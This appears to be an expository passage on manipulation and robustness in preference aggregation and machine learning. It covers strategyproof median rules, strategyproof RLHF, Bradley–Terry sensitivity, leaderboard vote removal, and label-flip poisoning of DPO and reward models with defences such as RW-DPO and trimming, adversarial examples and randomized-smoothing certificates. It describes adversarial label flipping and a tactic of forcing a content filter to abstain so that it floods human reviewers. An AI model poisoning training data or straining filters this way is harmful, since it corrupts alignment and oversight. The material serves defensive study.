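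Rules that satisfy the Pareto condition have exactly one manipulator, who may have little influence while everyone is honest. For example, under the distance-weighted rule for two people, honest reports of 0° and 20° give 16.6°. The first person, who is the manipulator, can get 0° by reporting about −29°. The second person, whose degree is 0, can also gain from lying, since reporting about 26° gives 20°. But as long as the first person reports 0°, the second can never move the result more than 30° from 0°.

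If people keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain from another change, the manipulator gets exactly what they want. A Pareto rule then works like a dictatorship, even if it looked harmless when everyone reported honestly.

To exploit this power, however, the manipulator has to know what the others will report. Under Baigent's rule with t = 100, person 2 is the manipulator and must report a direction 178.8° from person 1's report to put the result 90° from it. If person 2 misjudges person 1's report by 1°, the result ends up 51° or 157° away instead.

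A discontinuous rule may have no manipulator and still reward lying. One such rule averages two people's reported angles as numbers from 0° to 360°. Neither person is a manipulator, because each can move the result across only half the circle by changing their own report. But if one person wants 0° and the other wants 20°, the second can get 20° instead of 10° by reporting 40°.

### The mean and the median

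A continuous rule can remove the reason to lie when the options are points on a line. Suppose five people are choosing an office temperature and prefer 18, 19, 21, 22 and 25 °C. The mean and the median are both 21 °C. The table shows what happens if the person who wants 25 °C reports a different temperature.

| Fifth person's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (honest) | 21 | 21 |
| 30 | 22 | 21 |
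| 45 | 25 | 21 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 16 | 19 |

The mean moves by a fifth of any change in this person's report, so if reports have no limits, the person can obtain any mean. The median equals the person's report if that report lies between 19 and 21, and otherwise equals the nearer of those two temperatures. An honest report therefore gives the available temperature closest to the person's favourite.

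If preferences are single-peaked, nobody can improve the outcome of a median rule for themselves by lying about their favourite. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin characterised the anonymous rules that have this property and use only people's favourites. Each takes the median of the reported favourites and some extra votes that the designer fixes in advance.

On a line, the mean and the median are both continuous, anonymous and unanimous, so these conditions alone neither cause nor prevent profitable lying. Both rules can meet the conditions there because a line has no hole for the results to wrap around.

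The median protects against large lies but not against small errors in the middle report. If the person who wants 21 reports 21.5 by mistake, the median rises by 0.5 and the mean by only 0.1. If two of the five people lie, they can move the median no further than the lowest or highest honest report, but three liars can put it anywhere.

### Annotators with a stake in the model

People who label training data may care how the resulting model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each have their own reward function and may misreport it. The developer wants to maximise the average of their true rewards. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting.

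In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can provably make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad, even with plenty of data. Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to lie, but in the worst case any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers.

The proof models training as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one voter or always chooses between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or both options may be almost worthless to everybody.

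The median helps against labellers who lie if the developer can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behaviour independently, within a fixed range. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of such features. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If the estimates were exact, the best policy would set each feature to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its median weight. A labeller cannot change that sign in their own favour by lying.

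This policy jumps when a median weight changes sign, yet it gives labellers little reason to lie. With n comparisons per labeller, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The policy also approaches the best one as n and the number of labellers, k, both grow, but the guarantee requires n to grow faster than k².

Another approach is to train the aggregation rule itself and penalise regret, the most that anyone could gain by lying. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that training can underestimate regret because its search for advantageous lies is imperfect. A rule may then look safe until a more thorough search finds such a lie. They list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

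### How much a few labels can change

Labels can also be wrong because someone tampered with them or an annotator made a mistake. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyses how small changes affect the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning comparisons into scores. In this model, the odds that people prefer A to C equal the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C.

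Suppose 99 of 100 people prefer A to B, 2% of people prefer B to C, and nobody has compared A with C. The model predicts odds of 99 × 2/98, or about 2 to 1, for A over C, which means that 67% prefer A. If one person switches from preferring A to preferring B, the prediction falls to 50%. If the only person who preferred B switches to A instead, the odds become infinite and the prediction rises to 100%.

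The formula is continuous as long as every share is strictly between 0 and 100%, but it has no Lipschitz constant because its slope can be arbitrarily large. In this example, the slope with respect to the first share is 22. If all pairs of shares are equally likely, the slope exceeds 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. Steep slopes matter more when a dataset contains many nearly unanimous preferences.

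Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on invented comparisons of dogs, cats and birds, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and the second beat the third in a share that they varied from 0 to 100%. No example compared the first with the third. Fairly small changes in the share moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 100%. But some of the large changes occurred where the formula doesn't predict any. They tentatively attribute this to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. Their theory also suggests that asking people to rank three or more answers at once would make the fitted model less sensitive, though such data cost more to collect.

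Leaderboards that rank language models use the same kind of scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first, and recomputed the scores without those votes.

| Leaderboard (human votes) | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
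| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, one GPT-4 version lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing these votes moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another GPT-4 version, because their scores were so close. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Their results concern worst-case removals of votes from rankings, so they don't show that two votes could change a trained model.

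Trained reward models seem to need many more false labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped randomly chosen labels in a standard preference dataset and trained reward models on it. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%.

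Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on ordinary tests by only 0.9 percentage points, although the reward model reversed its preference on 11% of pairs. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were swapped, a reward model trained on clean labels rated the selected answers no better than random ones, while the corrupted model's own scores kept rising.

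It also matters which labels are false. When Wu swapped the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs, the smaller model reversed its preference on 23% of pairs. When the labels on the closest 30% were swapped instead, it reversed its preference on 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%).

Annotators may not notice such swaps. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they detected only 9% of these swaps.

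### Training with false labels

False labels on close pairs are also the hardest to find. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on detection when each pair has only one label. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a label is equally likely to be honest or swapped. An honest label then favours A 60% of the time, and a swapped one 40%. Even someone who knows these figures must misclassify at least 40% of such labels. If 99% of people prefer A, the minimum error is 1%.

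Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. Labels that the model agrees with keep a weight of 1. The more strongly the model contradicts a label, the lower its weight, and training treats a label with a weight below one half as reversed. The table compares RW-DPO with ordinary DPO and an earlier correction method, PLC-DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The figures are win rates against ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, as judged by a separate reward model.

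| Labels flipped at random | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Both corrections held their win rates steady. They also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage doesn't come from repairing flipped labels. RW-DPO down-weighted only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones.

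An adversary would choose which preference labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, studied deliberate flips with a simple type of policy and 160,000 comparisons. Flipping the 30% of labels with the greatest potential influence produced a DPO policy with a KL divergence of 0.155 from the one trained on clean labels. Leaving out the most influential 30% of pairs reduced the divergence to 0.018, and giving them less weight reduced it to 0.064.

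Developers can use this defence without identifying the false labels. For this type of policy, flipping a label changes its contribution to each training step by a fixed amount, whatever the policy's current parameters. Developers can therefore calculate each label's potential influence before training.

The test favours the defence, which discards the kind of pairs that this adversary targets. Trimming helped much less when the adversary instead chose flips to move the policy towards a particular target. Trimming combined with a penalty for leaving the starting policy reduced the shift to 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of false labels. Yang and colleagues call the 30% figure a severe stress test, and found that with fewer flips the defence can do more harm than good.

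### Small changes to an input

An adversary may alter an input to the finished model instead of its training data. A classifier assigns each input one of finitely many labels. If the input space is connected and the classifier uses at least two labels, it cannot be continuous, so it has a boundary where arbitrarily small changes to an input can change its label. No such classifier can therefore guarantee that every input keeps its label under all changes up to some fixed size.

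The boundary need not be near any input that people use. Suppose every picture of a cat is at least 2 away from every picture of a dog. Let f(x) be half of x's distance to the nearest dog picture minus half its distance to the nearest cat picture, and let the classifier answer "cat" when f(x) is positive. The function f has Lipschitz constant 1. It is at least 1 at every cat picture and at most −1 at every dog picture, so changing any of these pictures by less than 1 cannot alter the classifier's answer.

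Real networks often do much worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. These occur even in networks whose scores are continuous, so a topological jump is not their general cause. A continuous score can still be steep, particularly when an input has many parts. Suppose a score adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.01 changes the score by only 0.0001, but changing every pixel by that amount can change the score by 1.

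### Certified radii

A certified radius is a distance within which provably no change to an input can alter the label a classifier gives it. If the classifier labels inputs by the sign of a score f with Lipschitz constant L, then |f(x)|/L is a certified radius at x. But for large networks, the best known bound on L is often too large to give a useful radius.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid having to calculate L. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and return the label that the network gives most often. Let p be the probability of that label and q the probability of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

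R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p. If we know only p, we can replace q by 1 − p, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The method works because averaging over noise limits how fast p can change. Even if the original classifier jumps, p varies continuously with the input, and Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. For p to fall to one half, Φ⁻¹(p) must fall to zero, so the input has to move at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the value at the original input.

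Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each input. The procedure abstains if this limit is one half or less. The table shows the certified radius for σ = 0.5.

| Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none (abstain) |
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

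More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of unaltered images correctly with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, but none at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, they classified 44% correctly and certified 38% at a radius of 0.5 and 33% at a radius of 1.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each image before an ordinary classifier classified it.

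A radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The certificate doesn't cover a slight rotation if the rotation changes the image by a length of more than 0.5.

An adversary can also try to make the procedure abstain. The certificate rules out a change to a different label, but the procedure may still abstain on an altered input because it estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies. If a content filter sends abstentions to human reviewers, someone who can't get a harmful image accepted may still be able to overload the reviewers.
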